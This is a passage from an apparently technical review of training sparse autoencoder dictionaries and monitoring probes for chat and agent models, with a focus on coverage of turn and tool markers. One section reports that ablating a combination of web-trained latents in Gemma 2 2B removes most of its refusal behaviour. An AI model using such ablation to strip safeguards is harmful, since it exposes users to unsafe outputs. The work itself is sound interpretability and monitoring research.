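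On prompts with chat tokens, the original dictionaries have the lower loss in every layer. This is not clear evidence that they are better, because their loss is also below that of the unmodified model, so their reconstructions changed the model's predictions in a way that happened to suit the prompts. This can happen because chat models learn mainly to write replies and may predict a user's words poorly.

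A faithful reconstruction should leave the model's loss unchanged. The fine-tuned dictionaries come closer to this in layers 13 to 16, though only barely in layer 16, and the original dictionary comes closer in layer 12. The average distance from the unmodified loss is 0.067 for the fine-tuned dictionaries and 0.117 for the originals. Comparing the full next-token probabilities would be a better test, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average loss.

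This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of formatting either. Fine-tuning gave the dictionaries new text and more training, and it probably also changed the source of the activations from the base model to the chat model. The improvement on plain text, which contained no chat tokens, suggests that something besides the template contributed. Yeo and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data only as a chat dataset, so it is unclear whether they applied Gemma's template to it.

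### Whole conversations instead of blocks

Dictionary training usually packs text as pretraining does, joining documents end to end and cutting the result into blocks of equal length. A block of 2,048 tokens can contain the end of one conversation, all of a second and the beginning of a third. Unless the attention mask prevents it, tokens in the second conversation can attend to the first, so their activations depend on text that would be absent in normal use.

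*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST) to avoid this. FAST applies the model's chat template to each conversation and runs the model on that conversation alone. It stores the activations from many conversations in a buffer, shuffles them, trains the dictionary on half of the buffer and refills it. The dictionary still learns from a random mixture of tokens, but the model computes each token's activation within its own conversation.

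One study compared three ways of training sparse autoencoders on seven Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models, using 40.96 million tokens each time. The first used the Pile in blocks, the second used chat data in blocks, and the third applied FAST to the same chat data. The study measured squared reconstruction error on 5,000 conversations, both over all tokens and over only special tokens such as turn markers. It reports the errors as base-2 logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of two.

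In the most quoted result, for special tokens at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, the logarithm of the error is 5.1985 for web blocks and 0.6468 for FAST, so the error is about 23 times smaller with FAST. Over all tokens in the same layer, it is only about 1.5 times smaller. The table gives the factor by which the error falls from web blocks to chat blocks and from chat blocks to FAST. "Standard" and "JumpReLU" are two types of dictionary.

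| Model, layer and type | Special tokens, web to chat blocks | Special tokens, chat blocks to FAST | All tokens, web to chat blocks | All tokens, chat blocks to FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18, standard | 12.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18, JumpReLU | 16.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14, standard | 1.5 | 18.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20, standard | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
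| Llama-3.1-8B, 20, JumpReLU | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 4, standard | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This is the best evidence so far for the coverage claim because it measures reconstruction at formatting tokens separately. A dictionary trained on web text can reconstruct almost as well as the others on average but far worse at turn markers. The effect depends on the model, the layer and the type of dictionary. In an early layer of Llama-3.2-1B, it disappears for the standard dictionary, but for a JumpReLU dictionary of the same size, the special-token error is still about 19 times smaller when trained with FAST than with web blocks.

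The JumpReLU results need more caution because reconstruction errors are only comparable at similar numbers of active latents. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the JumpReLU dictionary trained on chat blocks has an error about 11,000 times smaller than the standard one's, which suggests that it uses a very large number of latents at once. A dictionary that uses enough latents can copy almost any activation without providing a useful description of it.

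All the dictionaries were also trained on only 40.96 million tokens, about a tenth of what each Qwen1.5 dictionary received. Part of FAST's advantage could be that its dictionaries learn faster, in which case the gap would narrow with longer training.

### What FAST changes at the start of a conversation

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of unrelated context. To support this, they measure how consistent the training gradient $g$ is, meaning the change that each batch of data suggests for the dictionary's weights:

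$$\mathrm{GSNR}(g) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

A high ratio means that different batches push the weights in similar directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio at the start of training was 0.50 with FAST, 0.26 with web blocks and 0.24 with chat blocks. After 100 steps, the figures were 0.37, 0.24 and 0.23, so chat text alone didn't raise the ratio.

The theoretical argument assumes that unrelated context adds zero-mean noise uncorrelated with the useful part of the gradient. Under this assumption the variance must rise and the ratio fall, so the theorem can't show that the assumption is correct. In a more direct test, putting 512 random tokens before each conversation while leaving the rest of FAST unchanged lowered the ratio.

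Repeated system prompts could also explain both results. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, conversations that open with the same system prompt have identical activations up to the user's first word. FAST trains the dictionary on these same vectors thousands of times, which makes the batches more alike. In a block, different text comes before each conversation, so the vectors vary. The random prefix also makes them vary, and it moves the first turn marker away from position 1, where activations are often massive.

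A fixed system prompt could also affect the reconstruction errors. A Qwen-style conversation with a system prompt, one question and one answer has six turn markers. If the system prompt never changes, the first three markers, one of which is the first token, have the same vectors in every conversation. A dictionary that memorised these three vectors could greatly reduce its average error at special tokens without reconstructing the markers after the user's request any better. Reporting the error separately for markers before and after the user's first word would show how much of the gain comes from memorisation.

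The template may also differ between the two kinds of chat training. Li and colleagues describe adding the template, which introduces the special tokens, as a step of FAST, but they describe the chat blocks only as joined conversations. If the blocks had no template, the second step in the table combines the effects of formatting and of keeping conversations whole. The improvement factors don't show whether the blocks had one, because the 12.9-fold improvement in Qwen2.5-7B would be surprising if the blocks contained no turn markers, and the 1.5-fold improvement in Qwen2.5-1.5B would be surprising if they contained many.

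Sequence length does not explain FAST's lower error on special tokens. FAST allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but 96.6% of conversations had at most 2,048. When FAST was limited to 2,048 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, its special-token error was still about six times lower than with chat blocks.

FAST's latents were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o rated each latent from Llama-3.2-3B using the five contexts that activated it most. It gave a high score to 21.1% of latents trained with FAST, 10.2% of those trained on chat blocks and 7.0% of those trained on web blocks.

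Li and colleagues then steered the models with latents that were highly active at special tokens, using 1,010 instructions. Moderate strengths, between 15 and 50, made the replies more relevant and engaging, while strengths above 100 led to repetition. They suggest that these latents encode essential reasoning abilities, but the pattern alone is weak evidence for this. Moderate steering with other latents might also change the style of replies in ways a judge prefers, and steering strongly enough in almost any direction damages a model. Comparing these latents with equally active ones from ordinary words would show whether the special tokens matter.

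### The case that web-trained dictionaries are good enough

Other results suggest that a dictionary doesn't need to be trained on conversations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and was trained on two billion tokens of web text. They then applied the dictionaries to chat data, first with the base model and then with the chat model.

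Moving from web text to chat data raised the FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added 2 to 3%. As in the Qwen1.5 experiment, changing the text had a larger effect than changing the model. The web-trained dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat model with chat data. The Qwen dictionaries showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

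One proposed explanation for the transfer is feature drift, in which fine-tuning mostly leaves the model's existing features in place but changes when they become active. For example, a feature for caution might respond to product warnings in the base model and to dangerous requests in the chat model. A dictionary that learned this feature from web pages would still work on the chat model, but a label based on those pages would no longer describe the feature accurately.

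To test the idea, they ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same web text and selected tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were a median of 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. They compared the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations, and measured how many active latents the two had in common:

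$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

Here $F$ is the set of active latents. The first ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The second was between 0.1 and 0.5. If two activations each use 100 latents and share 50, this ratio is 50/150, or 0.33. The dictionary therefore reconstructs the chat model's activations using a substantially different selection of its existing latents than it uses for the base model's.

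Their strongest evidence comes from refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took a sparse autoencoder trained on web data and ranked its latents by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, measured at the last token of the chat template. The best combination of the top 64 latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction. Yet removing this combination lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, roughly the same effect as removing the refusal direction itself. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of harmless requests.

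The result is surprising because a similarity of 0.51 leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length outside the combination. Most of that direction must be unnecessary for refusal, at least when the researchers intervene at every layer. A difference of means includes everything that varies between the two sets of requests, such as their subject and length, and a dictionary can omit much of that while still capturing what controls refusal.

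Yeo and colleagues also found working refusal latents in dictionaries trained on base models, before any fine-tuning on chat data. These latents were most active at the chat tokens at the end of the prompt. When the researchers suppressed a separate group of latents for harmful subjects, the refusal latents' activity at those tokens fell by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama-3.1 8B. Suppressing random groups 100 times as large reduced it by 5% and 19%. Some of the refusal latents have descriptions such as "phrases related to safety and expertise in product use", as expected under the feature-drift account.

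Dictionaries trained on little or no chat-formatted text can contain latents that are active at formatting tokens, represent something about the request and affect the model's behaviour. This is a serious objection to the strongest form of the coverage claim.

### What the average error leaves out

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well on average and still fail completely at formatting tokens. Suppose these tokens make up 3% of a conversation and have the same variance as other tokens. If a dictionary has an FVU of 0.20 on ordinary words and 1.00 on formatting tokens, its overall FVU is 0.224, an increase of 2.4 percentage points. This is well below the total of 7 to 8% that Galichin and colleagues report, if they mean percentage points. They give no separate figure for formatting tokens, and they leave out start and end tokens when they collect activations.

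The size of an 8% rise in FVU depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting value. If an FVU of 0.20 rises by 8 percentage points, it reaches 0.28, and the dictionary leaves 40% more variance unexplained than before. If it rises by 8% in relative terms, it reaches only 0.216, less than the 0.224 in the example.

The test of feature drift used web text for both models. That text contains no turn markers, so the test can't show whether existing latents are enough at these tokens. The overlap between active latents also needs a baseline, because the TopK dictionary always uses 100 latents and the weakest of them may change when the activation shifts very slightly. Measuring the overlap between two slightly perturbed copies of one base activation would show how low it gets without fine-tuning.

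The refusal experiment uses a formatting token, but its comparison with the base model changes both the model and the format. Galichin and colleagues recorded the chat model's activations at the end of its template, and the base model's at a line break after the bare request. Only 5 of the 64 selected latents were the same for both models. Some of that difference could come from the template rather than from fine-tuning. Running both models with and without the template would separate the two effects.

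In the refusal studies of Gemma 2 2B, Yeo and colleagues obtained a similarity of 0.86 with all the latents of a dictionary trained on the base model, and Galichin and colleagues obtained 0.51 with the best 64 latents of another. The dictionaries and methods differ, but both results are consistent with a web-trained dictionary spreading the refusal direction over many latents. In the Qwen1.5 experiment, the Pile dictionary also spread the direction over many latents, whereas the chat dictionary concentrated much of it in one.

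Coverage can fail in at least two ways. A dictionary may reconstruct an activation badly and lose the information in it. It may also reconstruct the activation well but describe it with dozens of loosely related latents, so a researcher looking for "refusal" finds no latent with that label. For refusal, dictionaries trained on web data often have the second problem but not the first.

The crosscoder results are also consistent with feature drift. Minder and colleagues found very few latents unique to the chat model, so both studies imply that the two models share nearly everything. But many of the latents unique to the chat model were active mainly on formatting tokens, so they would have little effect on an average over all tokens.

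### The two-by-two design

To isolate the effect of formatting, an experimenter would train four dictionaries on the same chat model.

| | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | plain documents | each document wrapped as a user message |
| Chat text | the same conversations, with blank lines between turns | the same conversations, normally formatted |

All four dictionaries would have the same size, number of training tokens and average number of active latents, and the experimenter would train each one with several random seeds. The two datasets with the template would also need the same proportion of formatting tokens, so the experimenter would cut the web documents into pieces about as long as a typical turn. The experimenter would then test every dictionary on new, normally formatted conversations.

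Let $E_{w0}$ and $E_{w1}$ be the errors of the web dictionaries without and with the template, and $E_{c0}$ and $E_{c1}$ those of the chat dictionaries. The average effects of the template and of the text are

$$\text{template} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(E_{w0} - E_{w1}) + (E_{c0} - E_{c1})\big], \qquad \text{text} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(E_{w0} - E_{c0}) + (E_{w1} - E_{c1})\big]$$

Comparing the two differences in the first formula is also useful, because the template may help with only one of the two kinds of text. The invented numbers below show two possible results.

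| Measurement | Web, no template | Web, template | Chat, no template | Chat, template | Template effect | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU at turn markers | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Share of refusal direction missed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

In the first row, the dictionary's training data must include the markers, but the text around them can be of any kind. In the second row, the template reduces the missing share by 0.05 with web text and by 0.40 with chat text. The training data must then include both the template and chat text, because the model forms a strong refusal signal at the formatting tokens only after a harmful request. Reporting only the average reduction of 0.225 would hide the difference between web and chat text.

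An experimenter would need to measure the autoencoder's error separately on turn markers, role names, line breaks and ordinary words, because role tags also change the activations at the words inside a turn.

None of the studies in this section trained all four dictionaries.

| Study | Web, no template | Web, template | Chat, no template | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 comparison | no | yes | no | yes |
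| Li and colleagues | yes | no | possibly, in blocks | yes |
| Yeo and colleagues | yes, on the base model | no | possibly, by fine-tuning | possibly, by fine-tuning |
| Galichin and colleagues | yes, on the base model | no | possibly | possibly |

The Qwen1.5 comparison is the best controlled, since it used one model and put the template around both kinds of text. It shows that the kind of text has a clear effect when the template is present. It can't show the effect of the template, because both dictionaries were trained with it. Testing that effect in the same model would require only two more dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data without the template.

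Even the full design would not separate the effect of model-written text from the effects of other properties of chat. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from 25 models, which may write in a different style from the model under study. Training on users' messages alone, as in the 100-million-token version of the Qwen1.5 experiment, removes that difference. Another version could keep the users' messages and have the model under study write the replies.

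### Data in released dictionaries

The same distinctions apply to dictionaries that researchers download. According to Li and colleagues, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both use block training. Yeo and colleagues tested versions trained on base-model activations, so the success of those dictionaries with refusal is evidence that they transfer to chat models, not that their training covered chat data. For Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, the norm filters and token exclusions described earlier are separate from the choice of training text. A developer could include millions of conversations and then drop the activations at some of their markers.

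A dictionary whose training data includes chat may still not cover formatting tokens. The conversations may lack the model's template or use a generic one with different markers. A dictionary for a base model may also have been trained on formatted conversations before the model had learned much about what the markers mean. Data labeled "web text" can also contain these markers, since Gemma Scope, and later the Qwen1.5 researchers, wrapped pretraining text in a chat template.

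## Building training and test data that cover formatting tokens

A dictionary or probe for a chat model needs to be trained and tested on data that resembles the conversations it will be used on. The steps below go from collecting conversations to scoring the finished tool. Experiments support some of these steps, and the rest are based on judgement.

| Step | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Render each conversation with the model's own template | Ties the tool to one template | Experiment for probes, mostly judgement for dictionaries |
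| 2. Include system prompts, tool descriptions, calls and results | Long, repetitive inputs | Judgement |
| 3. Use replies that the model wrote itself | Computing time to generate them | Judgement |
| 4. Keep conversations whole | Memory for long agent runs | Experiment |
| 5. Record a class label for each token | A little storage | Judgement |
| 6. State the rule for extreme norms and count what it removes | An extra count for each class | Experiment |
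| 7. Sample rare classes more often | Repeated activations and fewer ordinary ones | Judgement |
| 8. Score each class separately | A larger test set | Experiment |

### Rendering conversations and including tools

Rendering conversations with the model's own chat template adds the turn markers and gives the text in each turn the right role tags. Data for a probe should also include the same text under different tags, so that the probe can't learn to identify a role by its usual style.

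The safest record of a conversation is the list of token IDs that the model received, because rebuilding the conversation from saved messages can change the tokens. When a model calls a tool, a parser turns the call into a function name and arguments, and the template turns these back into text for the next turn. If the new text had different spacing, it would produce different tokens. Yuan and colleagues measured how much of an agent's input a server could reuse from one turn to the next. The result differed slightly from their estimate, and they name inconsistency between the parser and the template as one cause.

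System prompts and tool descriptions add many tokens but little variety. If 1,000 conversations open with the same 5,000 tokens, those openings supply five million activations, of which only 5,000 are different. A developer can vary the tools and their order, or count the shared opening once.

Filters for duplicates can cause the opposite problem by removing distinct conversations that share some text. Li and colleagues dropped every conversation that shared a 20-gram (a run of 20 words or characters) with an earlier one, which cut their data from 11.4 million conversations to 4.8 million. If a set of agent transcripts shared one system prompt, this filter would keep only the first. Comparing only the users' requests would avoid this.

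Real agent logs are hard to obtain because they can contain private code, passwords and customer records. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini traffic with personal information removed, but outside researchers rarely have such data. They can instead run open-weight models on public benchmarks, as Yuan and colleagues did on a server with two GPUs.

Data from one benchmark is not enough, because the mix of tool calls varies widely between benchmarks. Shell commands made up 50.5 to 87.8% of the calls on a data-analysis benchmark, while fetching web pages made up to 42.3% of the calls on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Benchmark runs may also differ from everyday use. A company with private logs of everyday use could test a public dictionary on them and publish only the scores.

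### The model's own replies

A chat model in use writes the assistant's turns itself, whereas public chat datasets contain replies from many other models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took user prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma 3 chat models write the responses. They fine-tuned dictionaries already trained on the base models, which made training on these conversations converge faster. Using the model's own responses is a reasonable precedent, but it doesn't show how much the source of the replies matters.

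For agents, generating replies also means running the tools. Developers should keep the failed runs, because they contain error messages and repeated attempts that a monitor will have to handle in practice. On GAIA, failed runs of Qwen with reasoning averaged 64,700 tokens, compared with 45,600 for successful ones. Limiting near-identical turns would keep one run with hundreds of failed edits from dominating the data.

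### Long transcripts

Training on whole conversations usually lowers the error at turn markers. Li and colleagues found that it also took 14.5 to 21.4% less time than training on blocks of web text, but nearly all of their conversations were short. Their method keeps at most 8,192 tokens of each conversation. In Yuan and colleagues' study, agent transcripts on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, averaged 68,700 to 80,100 tokens, so the method would keep only the first 10 to 12% of a transcript of average length.

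The beginning of a transcript is also unrepresentative of the whole. Agents tend to read files and search first, then edit and run commands. In several model configurations on SWE-bench Pro and the data-analysis benchmark, reading and searching fell from 60–80% of calls in the first quarter of a run to almost none in the last quarter. If transcripts were cut short, a dictionary's training data would therefore contain few of the calls that change files.

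Li and colleagues' method shuffles activations in a buffer of 262,144, which would hold only three or four average SWE-bench Pro transcripts if every activation were stored. Each training batch would then come from very few tasks. One solution is to run the model on the complete transcript but store only a random sample of its activations. At 2,000 per transcript, the buffer would hold activations from 131 transcripts, and each activation would still reflect the full conversation before it. This saves storage but not computing time, because the model still has to process every token.

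### A label for every token

The class label should give the token's type: turn marker, role name, template line break, reasoning marker, tool-call marker, tool-result marker or ordinary text. It should also record the role and position, and the first token of the sequence should have its own class. This choice of classes is a judgement about which differences matter. Researchers can merge classes later more easily than they can split them.

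The program that renders the conversation should assign the labels, since it can track which text comes from the template. Searching for matching strings afterwards would mislabel a word in a user's question as a role name if the two were identical. In Qwen's template, it would also mislabel the example call in the system turn's instructions as an actual tool call.

Storing one byte per token takes only 500 megabytes for 500 million tokens. Storing the activations for those tokens, at 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number, would take about four terabytes.

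Researchers already use role labels on large collections of agent transcripts. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses six billion latent activations to study how an agent's behaviour changed during training. The researchers kept only activations in the agent's own output and excluded the system prompt, environment updates and tool responses. This is sensible for studying what an agent does, but a dictionary trained only on the agent's output would get no training on tool results.

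### A stated rule for extreme norms

A developer can remove activations with extreme norms, rescale them, or handle their main direction separately with the PC1 bypass. Delisle and Tan's experiments show that removing them can make a dictionary fail on the tokens they came from. The rule therefore needs a count of what it removes from each class. If the developer reports only that the filter removed 0.8% of tokens, users can't tell that it removed every turn marker at the first position, which is where the dictionary will fail.

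Rescaling all activations by one number still leaves a few very large activations dominating the total squared norm, because each token's share of that total stays the same. McDougall and colleagues rescale this way, dividing by a fixed number so that the mean squared norm is 1, mainly to make the same training settings work across layers.

### How often a dictionary sees a tool marker

A developer might add some conversations to a large set of web text and assume that this covers formatting tokens. Suppose that the training data has 500 million tokens, of which 10% are chat, and that 2.5% of the chat tokens are formatting tokens. That gives 1.25 million formatting activations:

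$$500{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.025 = 1{,}250{,}000$$

If 4% of those are tool markers, there are 50,000 tool markers. Each call accounts for four of them, two around the call and two around its result, so they come from about 12,500 calls.

A batch of 4,096 tokens, the size used for Gemma Scope 2, would contain about 0.4 tool markers on average. If the data is well shuffled, about two-thirds of batches contain none. Each update of the dictionary's weights then depends almost entirely on other tokens, and reducing the sparse code's error at tool markers barely improves the training objective.

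Sampling rare classes more often can correct this. One way is to draw each class $c$ with a probability that depends on its number of tokens $n_c$:

$$q_c = \frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the data keeps its natural proportions, and with $\alpha = 0$, every class is equally common. The table applies this to the three-class example with the same total of 500 million training tokens.

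| $\alpha$ | Tool markers per batch | Other formatting tokens per batch | Ordinary tokens per batch | Average uses of each tool-marker activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 4,086 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 44 | 4,048 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 190 | 3,868 | 95 |
| 0 | 1,365 | 1,365 | 1,365 | 3,333 |

A value around 0.75 puts several tool markers in a typical batch and reduces the number of ordinary tokens by only about 1%. This choice is based on those counts rather than on an experiment with formatting tokens.

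Heavier oversampling repeats the same activations, so the dictionary may memorise the 12,500 calls instead of learning how calls vary in general. It can also use up latents on nearly identical tokens, leaving fewer for ordinary text. Collecting more conversations that include tool use is better than repeating the same ones, but takes more work.

Equal sampling would also conflict with some training methods. McDougall and colleagues penalise latents that activate very often, and a strong version of the penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. When two-thirds of the batch are formatting tokens, a latent that activates on all of them would be far above 10%.

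Balancing classes by removing common tokens can leave too little training data. *Successor Heads* (2023) trained a small dictionary on numbers, number words, days and months. Numbers dominated the data, but the researchers did not balance it because the dictionary would then have had too little data to generalise. They interpreted its latents only for number tokens and tested separately whether these interpretations carried over to the other kinds of word. The same approach suits a dictionary trained on few tool markers, since a developer can limit claims about it to the classes it covers.

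### One dictionary or several

A separate dictionary for formatting tokens would avoid the sampling problem, since none of its latents would go to ordinary text. Robotics research has examples of both designs. The robot models take camera images and a written instruction as input and produce movements, so their token positions also fall into very unequal classes.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses one dictionary for all positions. Most of the activations come from image patches, so the researchers gave the dictionary several times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, which leaves some for the words and movements. The position at which a latent is active then becomes part of its meaning. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead uses a separate dictionary for each combination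 of processing stream, task set and layer. Both approaches are workable, but they were used in different experiments, which don't show which is better for chat models.

The main advantage of one mixed dictionary is that researchers can compare its latents across positions. For example, they can check whether the latent that is active at the word "bomb" is also active at the turn marker after the request. With two dictionaries, the same direction would have an unrelated index in each, so researchers would first have to match the latents.

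A separate dictionary for formatting tokens would also have less training data. In the example, it would have 1.25 million activations, or about 76 per latent if it has 16,384 latents, and many of those activations would be nearly identical. Using separate dictionaries would also require each token's class label, to determine which dictionary to apply.

A mixed dictionary with moderate oversampling is therefore the better starting point, although this too is a judgement. A direct test would compare it with a pair of separate dictionaries that have the same total number of latents and are trained on the same activations equally often. If the pair reconstructed formatting tokens much better without losing accuracy on ordinary text, separate dictionaries might be worth the difficulty of matching latents.

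### Scoring each class separately

The rarer a class is, the less it affects an average score, and in the example formatting tokens make up only 0.25% of the data. If all classes have equal variance, and the FVU is 0.05 on ordinary tokens and 0.5 on formatting tokens, the average is

$$0.9975 \times 0.05 + 0.0025 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051$$

The dictionary misses half of the variance at formatting tokens, but its average score is only 0.001 higher than its score on ordinary text. Testing only on conversations would help little, because it would raise the average only to 0.061.

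In Li and colleagues' results for layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, the JumpReLU dictionary trained on whole conversations had an overall error about 1.9 times lower than the one trained on chat blocks. At special tokens, its error was about 330 times lower. The usual caution about comparing dictionaries with different numbers of active latents applies, but the overall error does not show how large the gap is at special tokens.

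The FVU for one class also depends on which mean it uses. For the tokens in class $c$,

$$\mathrm{FVU}_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_{i \in c} \lVert x_i - m \rVert^2}$$

where $m$ can be the mean of all tokens or the mean of the class. Suppose that the average activation at a turn marker lies at a distance of 10 from the overall mean, and that individual markers vary around their own average by a length of 1. A dictionary that always outputs the marker's average has a squared error of 1. With the overall mean, its FVU is about 1/101, or 0.01, which looks excellent. With the class mean, its FVU is 1, because it has lost everything that differs from one conversation to another, including any decision about the request.

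Both versions are worth reporting. The first shows whether the dictionary can produce the typical activation of the class, and the second shows whether it preserves differences within the class. If every conversation opens with the same marker, the class for the first token of the sequence may have no variation. The second version would then divide by zero, so the report should give the squared error instead.

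Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues found that reconstruction error at special tokens was about 37 times lower with whole-conversation training than with chat blocks. But when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the KL divergence at those tokens was about 51 times higher with whole-conversation training. A small error can matter more than a large one if the small error is in a direction that the model uses and the large one isn't. A test that reports results by token class should therefore measure both reconstruction error and KL divergence.

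### A minimum test report

Users can't judge a dictionary's coverage from the name of its dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary with 2.1 million latents trained on 136 billion tokens. Those tokens came from the pretraining data of GPT-4o's base model, and the researchers applied the dictionary to conversations with post-trained versions. They disclose this, which is good practice, but readers could better judge how far to trust a latent at turn markers if the paper also reported the dictionary's score there.

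The published reconstruction scores for Gemma Scope 2 also don't show how well the versions for chat models handle conversations, because McDougall and colleagues exclude padding, start and end tokens and use pretraining text unless they say otherwise. At the rate in the example, a test set of the same size, about 2.1 million tokens, would contain only about 210 tool markers, so a developer has to deliberately include conversations that use tools.

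The following items would be enough to reveal most coverage failures.

| Item | Dictionary | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Number of tokens in each class, template version, source of replies | Number of examples for each label and role, template version, token positions read |
| Exclusions | Rule for extreme norms, and share of each class removed | Same |
| Main scores | Both versions of FVU and the number of active latents, for each class | False alarms and missed cases at one fixed threshold, for each role and type of conversation |
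| Check on the meaning of the score | KL divergence for each class when reconstructions replace activations | Score of a simple classifier that sees only role and position |
| Held-out template | All scores on a template variant absent from training | Same, without changing the threshold |
| Held-out tool format | All scores on a format for tool descriptions, calls and results absent from training | Same, without changing the threshold |
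| Repeatability | Range over several random seeds | Same |

Kramár and colleagues offer a good example for the probe column. They report a separate error rate for each of nine test sets, which cover short prompts, conversations with several turns, long inputs and jailbreaks. Four of the nine contain kinds of data that they used neither to train the probes nor to set the threshold. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

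For agents, the split also has to put different tools in the training and test data. If the same tool description appears in both, a dictionary may do well on the test because it has memorised the opening of the conversation. All tokens from one conversation should also stay on the same side of the split, since they share most of their context.

Held-out templates are a fairer test of a dictionary when they are variants that the model already supports. A model may behave strangely in a template it never saw in post-training, and the dictionary could then score poorly even if it is sound. For Qwen3, the developer could train the dictionary with reasoning turned on and test it with reasoning turned off, which adds an empty reasoning block before the reply. A completely different template is still useful as a harder test if the developer first checks that the model's answers remain normal.

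The same applies to tool formats. The developer could hold out one way of describing tools or writing their arguments and keep the tasks the same. If a score drops on the held-out format, training a second dictionary or probe on that format shows whether the first one lacked coverage or the format is hard for any dictionary or probe of this type.

The test set must also have enough examples of each class. A probe that raises no false alarms on 20 harmless agent transcripts could still have an actual false alarm rate of about 14%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. With 300 transcripts and no false alarms, the upper limit falls to about 1%. These transcripts should be independent, because 300 turns from one long agent run would give much less evidence.
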